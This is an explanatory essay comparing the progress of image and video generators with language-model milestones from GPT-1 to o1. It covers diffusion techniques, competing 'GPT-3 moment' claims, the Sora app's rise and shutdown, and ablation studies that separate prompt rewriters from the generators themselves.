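# Comparing the maturity of image and video generation with that of language models

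## The milestones of language models and how image and video generators work

Image and video generators are machine-learning systems that produce pictures or video, usually from a written description. They developed alongside language models, which produce text and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers call each kind of data that a model reads or produces, such as text, images, video or sound, a modality. Because the history of language models is better known, people often describe progress in another modality by comparing it to a language-model milestone, a dated step in that history. For example, someone might say that video generation has reached its "GPT-3 moment". Judging such a claim takes some knowledge of what each milestone consisted of and what an image or video model computes when it runs.

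### Language models from GPT-1 to o1

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives most of the probability to "Paris". Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the average of −log p(next token | all earlier tokens) over a huge amount of text. This penalty is larger the less probability the model gave to the actual next token. To write, the model draws a token at random according to its probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats. The GPT series uses the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. In a transformer, an operation called attention lets the representation of each token draw on those of other tokens.

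The usual milestones all come from one company, OpenAI.

| Date | System | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | GPT-1 | Pre-training on plain text, then fine-tuning for each task |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | Zero-shot use |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | In-context learning |
| January 2022 | InstructGPT | Instruction tuning with human feedback |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | Mass use through a chat window |
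| March 2023 | GPT-4 | A large jump in exam results; images as input |
| September 2024 | o1 | Trained reasoning |

*Video models are in-context learners* (Hochlehnert, Wiedemer et al., 2026) describes the first three rows as a single progression in how people give a model a task, from fine-tuning to zero-shot prompting to in-context learning.

GPT-1 had 117 million weights. OpenAI first trained it to predict the next token in about 7,000 books, then trained it further on labelled examples of one task, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The first step used plain text, which is plentiful and needs no labels, and the model then needed comparatively little labelled data to do well. Each task still needed its own dataset and its own adjusted copy of the model.

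With GPT-2, about thirteen times larger than the first GPT, OpenAI showed that a model could attempt some tasks without further training. In this zero-shot use, the prompt "Translate into French: cheese" should produce "fromage". GPT-2 did many of these tasks badly. Its summaries of news articles, which the researchers obtained by adding "TL;DR:" after the text, scored barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. The milestone marks when the ability first appeared, well before anyone could rely on it. It also overlaps with the next milestone, since for translation the researchers had already put a few pairs of English and French sentences into the prompt.

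OpenAI's work on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, focused on in-context learning, in which a model does a task better because the prompt contains examples, while its weights stay the same. For example, the prompt "cold → hot, tall → short, early →" should produce "late". OpenAI compared prompts with no example, one example and as many as would fit, typically between ten and a hundred. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3's accuracy was 64.3%, 68.0% and 71.2% respectively. Hochlehnert and colleagues use a wider definition from earlier work, "Adaptation to properties within a context, yielding lower loss", where loss is the measure of error. They also adopt the language-model literature's distinction between task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the examples make clear which task and output format the user wants, and the model could already do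 the rest. In task learning, the model infers a rule from the examples, and further examples keep lowering the error.

All of these models continued text, which is often different from doing what a user asks. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 could reply with a list of similar requests, whereas InstructGPT gave the explanation. Instruction tuning addresses this problem by training a model further on instructions paired with good responses. Google had published a version of the method in 2021. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had about forty contractors write model answers and then rank the model's own answers from best to worst. OpenAI trained a second network to predict those rankings and used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights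 to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

ChatGPT was a newer base model given much the same training and offered free through a chat window. It differed mainly in its audience, which analysts at the bank UBS estimated at 100 million monthly users after two months. GPT-4 followed in March 2023. OpenAI withheld its size and most details of its training, but reported that it scored near the top tenth of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, where the model behind ChatGPT had scored near the bottom tenth.

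The last entry builds on an idea called chain-of-thought. In January 2022, researchers at Google found that large models solve more problems when the examples in the prompt include the working, such as "12 carriages, minus 5, plus 3: 12 − 5 = 7, 7 + 3 = 10, so the answer is 10." On a set of school arithmetic problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 18% to 57%. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing out intermediate steps gives it more computation and a place to keep partial results. Chain-of-thought began as a way of prompting, but OpenAI trained o1 to use it, with reinforcement learning that rewarded chains of reasoning that led to good answers. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, while GPT-4o, a contemporary model without this training,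 solved 12%.

### Generating a picture by removing noise

Most image and video generators with published designs use diffusion. A diffusion model learns to clean up a damaged picture, whereas a language model learns to continue a text.

To make a training example, engineers take an image x₀, draw random noise ε of the same size, and mix the two:

xₜ = aₜ·x₀ + bₜ·ε

The number t sets how much noise is mixed into the image. As t rises, aₜ falls from 1 towards 0 and bₜ rises from 0 towards 1, until hardly anything of the image remains. The network receives the noisy image xₜ, the value of t and a caption c, and estimates the noise. Training reduces ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, c)‖², the squared difference between the true noise ε and the network's estimate ε̂. An estimate of the noise also gives an estimate of the original image x₀, because x₀ = (xₜ − bₜ·ε)/aₜ.

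To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise, removes part of it and repeats, commonly a few dozen times. One large step would produce a blur, because many pictures are compatible with an input that is almost all noise, and the guess with the smallest squared error is their average. Each small step rules out some of those pictures, so the next estimate is sharper. Large shapes and layout settle first and fine texture last. Many newer systems use a closely related method, flow matching, in which the network predicts the direction of travel between noise and image instead of the noise itself.

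The caption guides every step. A text encoder, often taken from a language model, turns it into lists of numbers that the image network can attend to. Most systems amplify the caption's influence by computing one noise estimate with it and one without, then extrapolating from the second estimate past the first. The resulting pictures follow the prompt more closely but are less varied.

Diffusion differs from next-word prediction in three ways. First, a language model predicts one entry from a fixed list by giving every entry a probability, while a diffusion model produces a single best estimate for a whole grid of continuous numbers. Second, a diffusion model revises the whole picture at every step, whereas in ordinary text generation a token stays once the model has written it. Third, a language model needs more passes through the network to write a longer text, while the operator of a diffusion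 model chooses the number of passes, whatever the size of the picture.

### Latent space, the diffusion transformer and video

Running this procedure on raw pixels takes a lot of computation. The survey *Video Generation Models Explosion 2024*, dated January 2025, credits the solution to latent diffusion, the method behind the 2022 image model Stable Diffusion. Engineers first train an encoder network that compresses an image into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent space, and a decoder network that rebuilds the image from that grid. Stable Diffusion's encoder turns an image of 512 × 512 pixels in three colours (786,432 numbers) into a grid of 64 × 64 positions with four numbers each (16,384 numbers). The model adds and removes noise only on this grid, and the decoder turns the result into pixels. Detail that the encoder drops, such as very small lettering, is hard to recover.

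The network that estimated the noise was at first a U-Net, a design from image analysis that shrinks the grid and enlarges it again. In 2023 Peebles and Xie replaced it with a transformer, the architecture behind language models, but still trained it to remove noise. Their diffusion transformer cuts the latent grid into patches, treats each patch as a token and lets all patches attend to one another. The change mainly helped developers build larger models, because they could reuse techniques from language models for spreading one model over many processors.

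Video adds a time axis, which requires more computation, and well-captioned video is scarce. Early latent video models were built by freezing a trained image model and adding layers to align successive frames. Their encoders processed each frame separately, which caused flicker and wasted computation on content that barely changes between frames. Later encoders compress in both time and space and treat a still image as a one-frame video, so one model can train on both. OpenAI's first Sora, presented in February 2024 with clips of up to a minute, combined latent diffusion, a diffusion transformer and joint training on images and video. According to *Video Generation Models Explosion 2024*, the large video models had converged on this combination by the end of that year.

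A ten-second clip at 720p (1,280 × 720 pixels) and 24 frames per second contains 240 frames and about 660 million colour values. An encoder for Cosmos, a family of video models from the chip company Nvidia, shrinks time, height and width eightfold each, which would leave about 432,000 latent positions. Grouping these into patches of 2 × 2 gives about 108,000 tokens. If every token attends to every other, doubling the length of the clip doubles the number of tokens and quadruples the comparisons between them. Designers have tried to reduce this computation by letting each token attend only to tokens in its own frame and to those at the same position in other frames. CogVideoX, an open video model, dropped this restriction because when a head moves between two frames, the tokens covering it in the second frame cannot attend directly to those covering it in the first, and the head may change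 shape.

Full attention also means that the model denoises all the frames of a clip together rather than in viewing order. In most designs, information flows both ways in time, so the last frame can influence the first.

### Generating pictures token by token

Some image models work like language models. An encoder turns the picture into a grid of discrete codes from a fixed list, and a transformer predicts the codes one at a time, each from the caption and the codes before it. Researchers call this autoregressive generation. OpenAI's first DALL·E, in January 2021, represented each picture as 1,024 codes from a list of 8,192. Like GPT-3, it was trained to predict the next token. OpenAI switched to diffusion for DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, then returned to an autoregressive method in March 2025 for GPT-4o's image generator.

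Rounding each patch to the nearest entry in a list of discrete codes loses quality, so the large video models of 2024 kept continuous numbers. Some models are only partly autoregressive. Google's 2022 video model Phenaki used discrete codes but learned to fill in many masked codes at a time. To make a longer video, it held the existing codes fixed and generated the next segment after them, so it was autoregressive between segments but not within them.

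Image and video generators use language models in several ways. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI had a GPT model rewrite the training captions at greater length, then used a similar model to expand users' short prompts before they reached the generator. HunyuanVideo, an open model from the Chinese company Tencent, encodes prompts with a multimodal language model instead of a plain text encoder. The closest combination is a single network that handles several modalities. Meta's Transfusion (2024) trained one transformer to predict both the next token in text and the noise in images, and added together the penalties for errors in each.

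Companies publish few details about commercial systems of this last kind. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026) describes Google's current video line as a transformer that natively accepts text, images, video and audio. The card lists training data in all four modalities but does not give the training target, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the model predicts noise, tokens or both. Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview* adds that a single model returns both video and text.

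### What the leading products do in late 2026

Image models can now produce pictures at print resolution and accept other pictures as part of the request. Runway offers other companies' models alongside its own, and its *Product Updates & Changelog* lists three image models added in one November week. Kling 4.0 Image produces pictures at up to 8K, roughly 8,000 pixels across, and accepts up to ten reference images, which show the model what a person, product or style should look like. Minimax H3 Image accepts sixteen. Ideogram 4.6 works at up to 4K and can change a marked area without altering the rest. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* includes a card dated 6 October for Nano Banana 2.1, Google's newest image model. Google Cloud advertises that a smaller model, Nano Banana 2 Lite, can generate an image in as little as four seconds.

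In video, Google released Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash on 5 November 2026. In *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, Nangia (2026) announced native generation and editing of 15-second clips at a 30% lower price. Oberoi (2026) reported in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* that users can set the length to any whole number of seconds from three to fifteen. The clips include speech with matching lip movements. The previous version, Omni 1.1, was limited to ten seconds. *Gemini Omni Flash*, Google's developer specification, lists Omni 1.1 at 24 frames per second and at resolutions from 360p to 4K. The standard output is 720p, and the 1080p and 4K versions are upscaled.

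Users can make longer videos by asking Omni 1.1 to extend a clip ten seconds at a time, up to a total of 40 seconds. According to Google's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control*, the improvement over earlier models is that Omni 1.1 takes into account up to ten seconds of existing footage, rather than only the final second. Users can also set the first and last frames of a shot and have the model generate the frames between them, or supply up to three seconds of video as a reference for a character or a movement.

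ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, allows longer videos. *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* reports a single-pass limit of 30 seconds for Seedance 2.5, up from 15, with repeated extensions beyond that. Hochlehnert and colleagues note that it also accepts more reference files than Omni 1.1. OpenAI showed a 60-second video from the first Sora, but only as a demonstration, while Seedance 2.5 is open to customers. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) introduced a successor with synchronized dialogue and sound effects in September 2025, but the company has since left this market, withdrawing the Sora product on 26 April 2026.

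Users can now edit video through conversation. In the examples in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni*, the user starts with a video of a violinist, changes the setting, removes the violin, and then moves the view to over the player's shoulder, using one sentence for each edit. Each edit builds on the result of the last, so errors can accumulate. Google DeepMind's May 2026 model card for the first Omni Flash lists complete consistency across edits, complex motion and accurate lettering as remaining difficulties.

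## What it means to say that video has reached its GPT-3 stage

Since at least January 2024, investors, developers and researchers have compared video generation to stages in the history of language models. The stages they chose moved earlier, then later, then earlier again, even though the video models were improving, largely because they judged video by different standards.

### Placements from 2024 to 2026

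In *Why 2023 Was AI Video's Breakout Year*, Moore (2024) wrote on 31 January 2024 that AI video was "at GPT-2 level". Moore, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, had tracked 21 public products. Most made clips of three or four seconds, and users typically had to try several times to get a good one. Moore chose the GPT-2 comparison because everyday consumers were still some way from using these tools daily. Moore also asked when video's "ChatGPT moment" would come, and found no broad agreement among researchers and founders.

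OpenAI presented the first Sora the following month. Its clips ran to a minute, but two of its developers placed it at an earlier stage than Moore had placed the products before it. Tim Brooks and Bill Peebles, a co-inventor of the diffusion transformer, compared Sora to GPT-1 in a talk, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's Sora is the "GPT-1 of video"*. GPT-1 was basic research that became important through its successors, and they expected larger video models to bring similar gains. Yann LeCun, then Meta's head of AI, disagreed. He thought that predicting the world by generating pixels was wasteful and would fail, because uncertainty is much harder to handle in continuous sensory data than in text, which has a finite number of symbols.

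On 30 September 2025, OpenAI described the first Sora as "in many ways the GPT-1 moment for video" and its successor, Sora 2, as possibly "the GPT-3.5 moment for video". The first ChatGPT used GPT-3.5 models. OpenAI based the comparison mainly on physical accuracy and control. When a basketball player missed a shot in an earlier model's video, the ball might jump to the hoop, whereas in Sora 2 it would rebound off the backboard. The same announcement said that training on large-scale video data was in its infancy compared with language.

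In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, Peebles gave another reason for comparing Sora 2 with GPT-3.5. He said it had broken through a "usability barrier" and that people were adopting such models in large numbers. He thought video would need "a GPT-4 breakthrough" before scientists could run experiments inside a model.

Later assessments of video's maturity were lower. In June 2026, *Is Video AI Having Its GPT-3 Moment?* (2026), by the investment firm Activant Capital, put video roughly where language models had been in 2020. The leading models made striking short clips, but quality fell quickly after fifteen seconds and each clip was expensive to produce. In November 2026, Hochlehnert and colleagues used in-context learning as the marker of the GPT-3 moment, having just demonstrated it in unmodified video models.

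| What the speaker placed | Stage | Date of the language milestone | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video products, January 2024 | GPT-2 | February 2019 | 4 years 11 months |
| Sora, February 2024 | GPT-1 | June 2018 | 5 years 8 months |
| Sora 2, September 2025 | GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 2 years 10 months |
| Leading video models, June 2026 | Language models of 2020 | 2020 | About 6 years |
| Gemini Omni 1.1 and Seedance 2.5, November 2026 | GPT-3 | May 2020 | 6 years 6 months |

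These lags cannot all measure the same thing. Sora 2 was announced fourteen months before the November 2026 paper. If video generation had made no progress in that time, its lag behind language would have grown by fourteen months, to four years. The placements imply that it grew by three years and eight months, which could only happen if the best video models had become much worse.

The two placements from early 2024 conflict for a similar reason. Moore was asking how close video was to everyday use, while Brooks and Peebles were describing the start of a research programme. Developers also have a reason to place a research demonstration at an early stage, since it suggests most of the improvement is still to come. When they launch a consumer app, they have more reason to compare it with the model behind ChatGPT.

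In TechRadar's *'Not just generating images. It’s thinking'*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says of ChatGPT Images 2.0 that "It's like going from GPT-3 to GPT-5 all at once". The new model rendered lettering and layouts more accurately and added a reasoning step before drawing. Altman was describing the size of the improvement, so his remark does not clearly place image generation at a stage. Taken literally, it would put the previous image model level with GPT-3. The AI Track's *OpenAI Releases ChatGPT Images 2.0 With Visual Reasoning* dates that model to December 2025 and the new one to 21 April 2026. On that reading, image generation would have made in about four months an advance that took language models more than five years.

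### What people mean by a "moment"

People use the word "moment" in at least five senses. One is a change in method, such as GPT-3's in-context learning, which Hochlehnert and colleagues look for in video. Researchers can settle such a claim by adding examples and measuring whether the error falls. Even if it does, the model may still be too inaccurate for practical work.

Another sense is the quality of the output. OpenAI's remarks about rebounds and gymnastics concern quality, as do Altman's praise for the beauty of the new images and Peebles's description of a GPT-4 stage, which he tied to a further jump in model quality and to reliability. Quality is harder to compare across modalities because there is no common unit. A basketball that obeys the laws of physics has no obvious equivalent in an essay, so matching levels of video to levels of writing requires judgment.

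A third possibility is breadth, the range of tasks that one model can do. GPT-3 could translate, answer trivia questions and do simple arithmetic without separate training for each. A video generator could make excellent advertisements and still be narrow in this sense. Hochlehnert and colleagues mean breadth as well as method, since they consider in-context learning crucial for moving from task-specific models to a single general-purpose one.

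Moore, and Peebles in his interview, judge video's stage by mass adoption. The comparison with GPT-3 is misleading here because its users were mainly developers, and the general public arrived two and a half years later with ChatGPT. Anyone who expects video's "GPT-3 moment" to bring millions of new users is probably thinking of ChatGPT.

Finally, a stage can mean a position on a curve that is still rising, which is how Brooks and Peebles used "GPT-1". Such a statement is partly a prediction, because people now regard GPT-1 as a milestone because of the models that followed it. Nobody examining GPT-1 alone in 2018 could have established that it would lead to a successful series. LeCun objected to the prediction, and he could have accepted everything Sora's developers said about its existing clips.

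Language models reached these points at different times, so video can have reached the GPT-3 stage in one sense but not in another.

### Sora and mass adoption

Adoption seems the easiest of these senses to check, since companies count their users, and Sora is a well-documented case. OpenAI released the Sora app for the iPhone together with Sora 2, at first by invitation in the United States and Canada. After recording themselves once, users could place their likeness in any generated scene, and they could also remix other people's clips. AP (2026) described the app as an attempt to win some of the attention, and perhaps the advertising money, that short videos attract on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram.

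The early figures supported Peebles. Sora topped Apple's App Store and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). In the Sequoia Capital interview, Rohan Sahai, who led the product team, reported almost seven million generations a day. Nearly everyone who got into the app made something on the first day, and people who came back made something about 70% of the time.

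Use soon declined. Axios reports that downloads had dropped 45% by January. Daily users peaked at about one million and later fell below 500,000, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Kotaku. Fast Company Middle East cites an outside estimate of slightly more than a million weekly users in early 2026, compared with about 900 million for ChatGPT. Downloads were a poor guide to lasting use because they include people who try an app once and leave.

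Sora was also expensive to run and brought in little revenue. Activant Capital puts its lifetime revenue from in-app purchases at $1.4 million, against $1.9 billion for ChatGPT over the same period. A person familiar with the matter told the Journal that Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day, while Activant repeats a figure of $15 million a day for computing alone. Activant also cites an estimate by the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald that a ten-second clip cost about $1.30, based on 40 minutes of processor time at almost $2 an hour. At that price, $15 million would pay for about 11.5 million clips a day, well above the number Sahai gave. The Journal's figure is better supported, though it rests on a single anonymous source.

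OpenAI announced Sora's closure on 24 March 2026, and the product ended on 26 April. Axios's *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reported that the company also decided against offering video generation within ChatGPT. In Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson cited the need to focus and the growing demand for compute. The Sora team would continue researching world simulation for robotics. Altman said that OpenAI needed to concentrate its computing and product capacity on "automated researchers and companies", according to Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator*.

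*OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that the Sora team proposed training a new video model for ChatGPT, but the company rejected the proposal because of the cost. OpenAI reportedly moved Sora's computing capacity to a new model for coding and business products. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* also mentions copyright problems and worries inside the company that low-quality clips would damage its brand. AP reports that OpenAI had restricted videos of public figures such as Martin Luther King Jr. after complaints from families and an actors' union. Disney's planned $1 billion investment ended when the app did, before any money was paid.

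These reasons concern money, computing capacity, law and reputation. Nobody at OpenAI said that the model had become worse or that a competitor's better clips had forced the decision. If adoption determined the stage, video would have reached its GPT-3.5 stage in the autumn of 2025 and fallen back a few months later, even though the technology stayed the same or improved. Few people who talk about stages of technical progress would accept that result.

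Sora was also only one way of selling video generation. Activant Capital argues that OpenAI chose the wrong customers. Most people have no regular need for generated video, and at $1.30 a clip, about fifteen clips would use up a $20 monthly subscription. Businesses that already pay for filming can save money even if the clips need correction. Activant reports that Kling, a video service owned by the Chinese company Kuaishou, had 60 million users and annual recurring revenue of $240 million by December 2025. That user count is hard to compare with Sora's because it does not show how many people use Kling each day or week.

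Sora may return in a different form. In October 2026, The Information published *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*. According to a Chinese summary of that report, *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (Yang, 2026), OpenAI was in talks to transfer Sora to a startup founded by Peebles, the film producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and a former Dropbox executive. The startup would sell tools to film-makers. The two sides had not agreed terms, and it was unclear whether the startup would receive the model's weights.

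The evidence of mass adoption is stronger for image generation than for video. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports that people create more than three billion images a week with the company's products. Images are cheaper to make than video, and ChatGPT's existing users can request one without installing another app. The difference in use therefore reflects price and distribution as well as model ability.

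### What a scale of stages requires

The claim that "video is at the GPT-3 stage" is informative only if there is a test for whether a model has reached that stage. People who disagree about video should get the same answer when they apply the test. The test also needs a threshold. GPT-2 had some zero-shot ability, but its results were weak, so the date at which language models reached the stage is earlier if the ability only has to exist than if it has to be reliable. The threshold for video has to be comparable to the one chosen for language.

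The stages must also come in the same order in both modalities. Otherwise a model could pass the test for a late stage but fail the test for an earlier one, and no single label would describe it. OpenAI's statement that Sora 2 was "jumping straight" from the first stage to GPT-3.5 raises this problem. If the stages are ordered, a model at GPT-3.5 would also have the abilities that define GPT-2 and GPT-3. The announcement supports the label with sample videos and descriptions, but includes no test of whether Sora 2 learned from examples in its prompt.

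The record so far suggests that video models may have reached mass use before in-context learning, the reverse of the order in language models. Language models showed in-context learning two and a half years before they came into mass use. Sora already had about a million daily users in late 2025, a year before Hochlehnert and colleagues published their results on in-context learning in video. This evidence is weak, because video models may have had the ability before anyone demonstrated it, and Sora's audience was small compared with ChatGPT's.

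Activant Capital raises a more basic doubt about whether video models are following a single path. It argues that language models were converging on the same general abilities, while video models are developing separate styles, with Google's Veo tending towards photorealism and Kling towards structured film-making. Ranking video models by stage would make little sense if they only diverged, but the firm also expects raw quality to converge as clips approach full realism. Models with different styles can still be compared on a narrower measure, such as how often objects obey the laws of physics.

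With a test for each stage and a shared order, the stages form an ordinal scale. The psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished ordinal from interval scales in 1946. If three runners finish a race in 50, 51 and 60 seconds, their positions are ordinal because they give the order of finish but not the fact that one gap was nine times as long as the other. Temperature in degrees Celsius is an interval scale because the difference between 10 and 20 degrees is the same as the difference between 20 and 30.

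An ordinal scale keeps all its information under any renumbering that preserves the order, so the runners could equally well be numbered 1, 2 and 50. An interval scale keeps all its information only under changes of the form y = a·x + b, with a greater than zero, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. These changes preserve the ratio of one difference to another, so we can meaningfully say that one rise in temperature was twice as large as another, but not that one rise in rank was.

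OpenAI chose the GPT numbers as product names, so equal steps between them don't represent equal amounts of time or growth. GPT-2 came eight months after GPT-1, and GPT-3 came fifteen months after GPT-2. The half-step from GPT-3 to the version of GPT-3.5 used in ChatGPT took thirty months, and the next half-step, to GPT-4, took four. GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2, a far bigger increase than from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

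An ordinal scale is enough for saying that one video model has passed a milestone that another has not. Predicting when video will reach the next stage also requires comparable spacing, which means that the intervals between stages in video are roughly proportional to those in language:

date in video = a + b × date in language

Here b is the relative pace, which is below one if video passes through the stages faster, and a shifts the whole sequence in time. Two placements are enough to calculate a and b, but at least one more is needed to check whether the formula holds.

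OpenAI's two placements match the first Sora with GPT-1 and Sora 2 with ChatGPT. Language models took 53 months to get from GPT-1 to ChatGPT, and video took 19 months to get from the first Sora to Sora 2, so b is about 0.36. GPT-3 came 23 months after GPT-1, so at that ratio video would have reached its GPT-3 stage about eight months after the first Sora, in October 2024. The in-context learning results date from November 2026, two years later. The discrepancy could be due to uneven spacing between stages, or to the different tests that OpenAI and Hochlehnert and colleagues used. The dates alone are not enough to tell which.

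## Which system is being compared: model, product or agent

In 2026, a language model does part of the work inside many image and video products, so video generation and language models often aren't separate systems that can be compared. A test score can describe a model (one set of trained weights), a product (everything between a user's request and the finished clip) or an agent (a language model that works through a task using software tools). If a video product solves a puzzle because a language model inside it found the answer, the result is evidence about language models, and using it to place the product at the GPT-3 stage would compare one language model with another.

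Researchers can sometimes separate the parts with an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one component and measures the change.

### Prompt rewriting

Many services pass the user's request through a language model before the generator receives it. Google Cloud's *Turn off Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's prompt rewriter* describes how Gemini adds visual detail, camera movements and sound effects to prompts for Veo, an earlier line of Google video models. Google's image model Imagen has a similar rewriter. Longer prompts usually give better results, but a rewriter can also solve the problem the user set. If someone supplies an unfinished Sudoku and asks for a video of it being completed, the language model can put the missing digits into the prompt, so the generator only has to draw them.

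This possibility complicates the results of *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of Veo 3. The researchers used a preview model for which the rewriter was on by default, according to Google Cloud's *关闭提示重写器*, an earlier Chinese version of the same documentation. They treated the rewriter and generator as a single black box and wrote that the Sudoku solutions probably came from the language model. To see whether this also explained other results, they gave the input images to Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, which could not reliably solve three key tasks: robot navigation, mazes and completing a symmetrical pattern.

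The check makes it unlikely that Gemini regularly solved these tasks in full and gave the solutions to the generator. It doesn't rule out partial help, such as a clearer statement of the rules. Occasional solutions could also matter, because the study often counted the best of ten attempts. If a language model found the route through a maze one time in five and wrote a fresh prompt for each attempt, at least one of ten prompts would contain the route 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Gemini also beat Veo 3 on small mazes presented as text, so its trouble with pictures was at least partly in reading them. Gemini's failures alone don't show that the generator would have succeeded without a rewriter.

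The study still supports comparing the combined system with the language model alone. The combined system did better on the larger mazes, which suggests that the generator contributed something. Isolating that contribution requires running the generator with the rewriter off, and Google's current documentation describes that option only for Veo 2.

Tong, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking with Video*, ran this ablation on Alibaba's video model Wan 2.5. With the rewriter on, the last frame showed the right answer to 78.4% of problems from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions, and accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, was 74.1%. Both scores fell to zero with the rewriter off.

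Sora 2 spoke the right answer to 98.9% of the GSM8K problems, but they could not control its rewriter. They instead examined 115 videos in which Sora 2 had answered text-based questions correctly both on screen and aloud. The working was fully correct in only 14% of these videos and unreadable or wrong in 43%. One would expect this if the answers came from a language model rather than from the working on screen.

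In *Pixel is All You Need*, Chu, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed each generator a card with a printed question and an empty answer box, and told it to complete the task on the card. The six kinds of task ranged from copying a string to arithmetic and factual recall. They tested the generators with and without a rewriter, then added an important control by deleting only the answer from the rewritten prompt.

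| Model | Output | Rewriter off | Rewriter on | Answer deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-H3 | Video | 1.4% | 98.3% | 0% |
| Wan 3.0 | Video | 0% | 83.3% | Not available |
| Cosmos3 | Video | 0% | 13.6% | 0% |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | Image | 0% | 86.0% | 0% |
| FLUX.3-klein | Image | 0% | 83.4% | 0% |

A rewriter adds an explanation of the task to the prompt as well as the answer. With the rewriter off, most generators failed even to copy a string, so the original prompt may not have made clear that they should write in the box. With only the answer deleted and the explanation kept, the generators still got none of the arithmetic and factual questions right. When Chu and colleagues trained four image generators further on the tasks, the generators learned to copy new strings with 80% to 93% accuracy, but stayed at 2% or below on arithmetic and factual questions, even those they had trained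 on.

These experiments used written questions, where a language model has an obvious advantage. On a visual puzzle called Arc Connect, by contrast, Tong and colleagues found that Sora 2's spoken answer was right 12% of the time, while the answer marked in most of its frames was right 68% of the time. If a language model had supplied the solution, the spoken answer should have been about as accurate as the drawn one. This evidence is only suggestive, since a system can speak badly for other reasons. For example, even with its rewriter on, Wan 2.5 spoke the right answer to only 31.9% of the GSM8K problems.

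Researchers can also keep the task fixed and change the picture. *Visual prompt engineering for video models* (Geirhos, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a test in which a ball rolls down ramps into one of three buckets. An image editor turned the line drawings into realistic photographs of a billiard ball and wooden shelves. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 59.3% for Veo 3.1 and from 56.3% to 67.5% for Gemini Omni Flash. Most models did not improve significantly with a version that had depth but unnatural textures, so realism seems to have caused the improvement. However, the photographs might also be easier for a language model to interpret. Testing a language model on both versions without a video generator would show how much of the gain comes from the generator.

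### Models trained on several modalities

A jointly trained model may have no separate prompt rewriter to switch off. Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* describes Omni as combining Gemini's reasoning and world knowledge with video generation. One sample prompt asks for 26 unusual objects, one for each letter of the alphabet. Each object appears with its handwritten letter for about nine frames, so the whole sequence takes just under ten seconds at 24 frames per second. The system has to choose the objects, keep to the timing and draw everything convincingly. Language models already had the knowledge needed to choose the objects, so a better clip may reflect little progress in video generation.

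Rendered text has the same problem, since a poster can improve because the system chooses better words or because it draws letters more accurately. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) attributes substantial gains in text rendering to a prompt rewriter, which helps partly because users ask for a title without specifying its wording. A test that supplies the exact words better measures how accurately the system draws them. After Chu and colleagues trained image generators to write answers supplied in the prompt, FLUX.3-klein wrote 99.0% of them correctly and LongCat-Image-Edit 52.5%. Prompts that specify every object, colour and position can test instruction following in a similar way, because they leave little for a language model to infer.

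Commercial systems rarely let evaluators test the image component separately from the language component. GPT-Image-2.5, Gemini-3-Pro-Image and Nano Banana 2.1 answered between 92% and 98% of the card questions, but the language component was always on. These scores are useful for comparing products with one another or with earlier versions, but not for measuring how far the image component has advanced.

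Open models offer a better comparison, because researchers can ask the same system for an answer in text or in a picture. BAGEL correctly answered 83% of 450 card questions in text, but none when it had to draw the answer directly. SenseNova's drawn answers were right 18.7% of the time, or 96.0% when it first reasoned in text. In a sample of 300 questions, its written reasoning contained the right answer 290 times, and it then drew 287 of those answers correctly. It drew only one correct answer in the ten cases where the reasoning didn't contain it. For symbolic questions, then, these systems are much more mature in text than in pictures.

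Two ablations help explain such gaps. One turns off the written reasoning, which removes one contribution from language. The other puts the answer in the prompt to test whether the system can draw it. A third model, Emu3.5, drew only 27.0% of the answers it was given, so drawing was itself a weakness. Its written reasoning hardly helped, because its image component does not receive the text component's answer.

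Neither ablation removes what a model learned from text during training. Removing it would require training a comparable model without the text data, which would be expensive at commercial scale. Hochlehnert and colleagues leave open whether a video-only model would show in-context learning. This matters for the claim that video has reached its GPT-3 stage, because Gemini's language models could already learn from examples. The written rule stayed the same whether or not the prompt included examples, so the visual examples caused the improvement. But the part of Omni that learned from them may have gained much of that ability from training on text.

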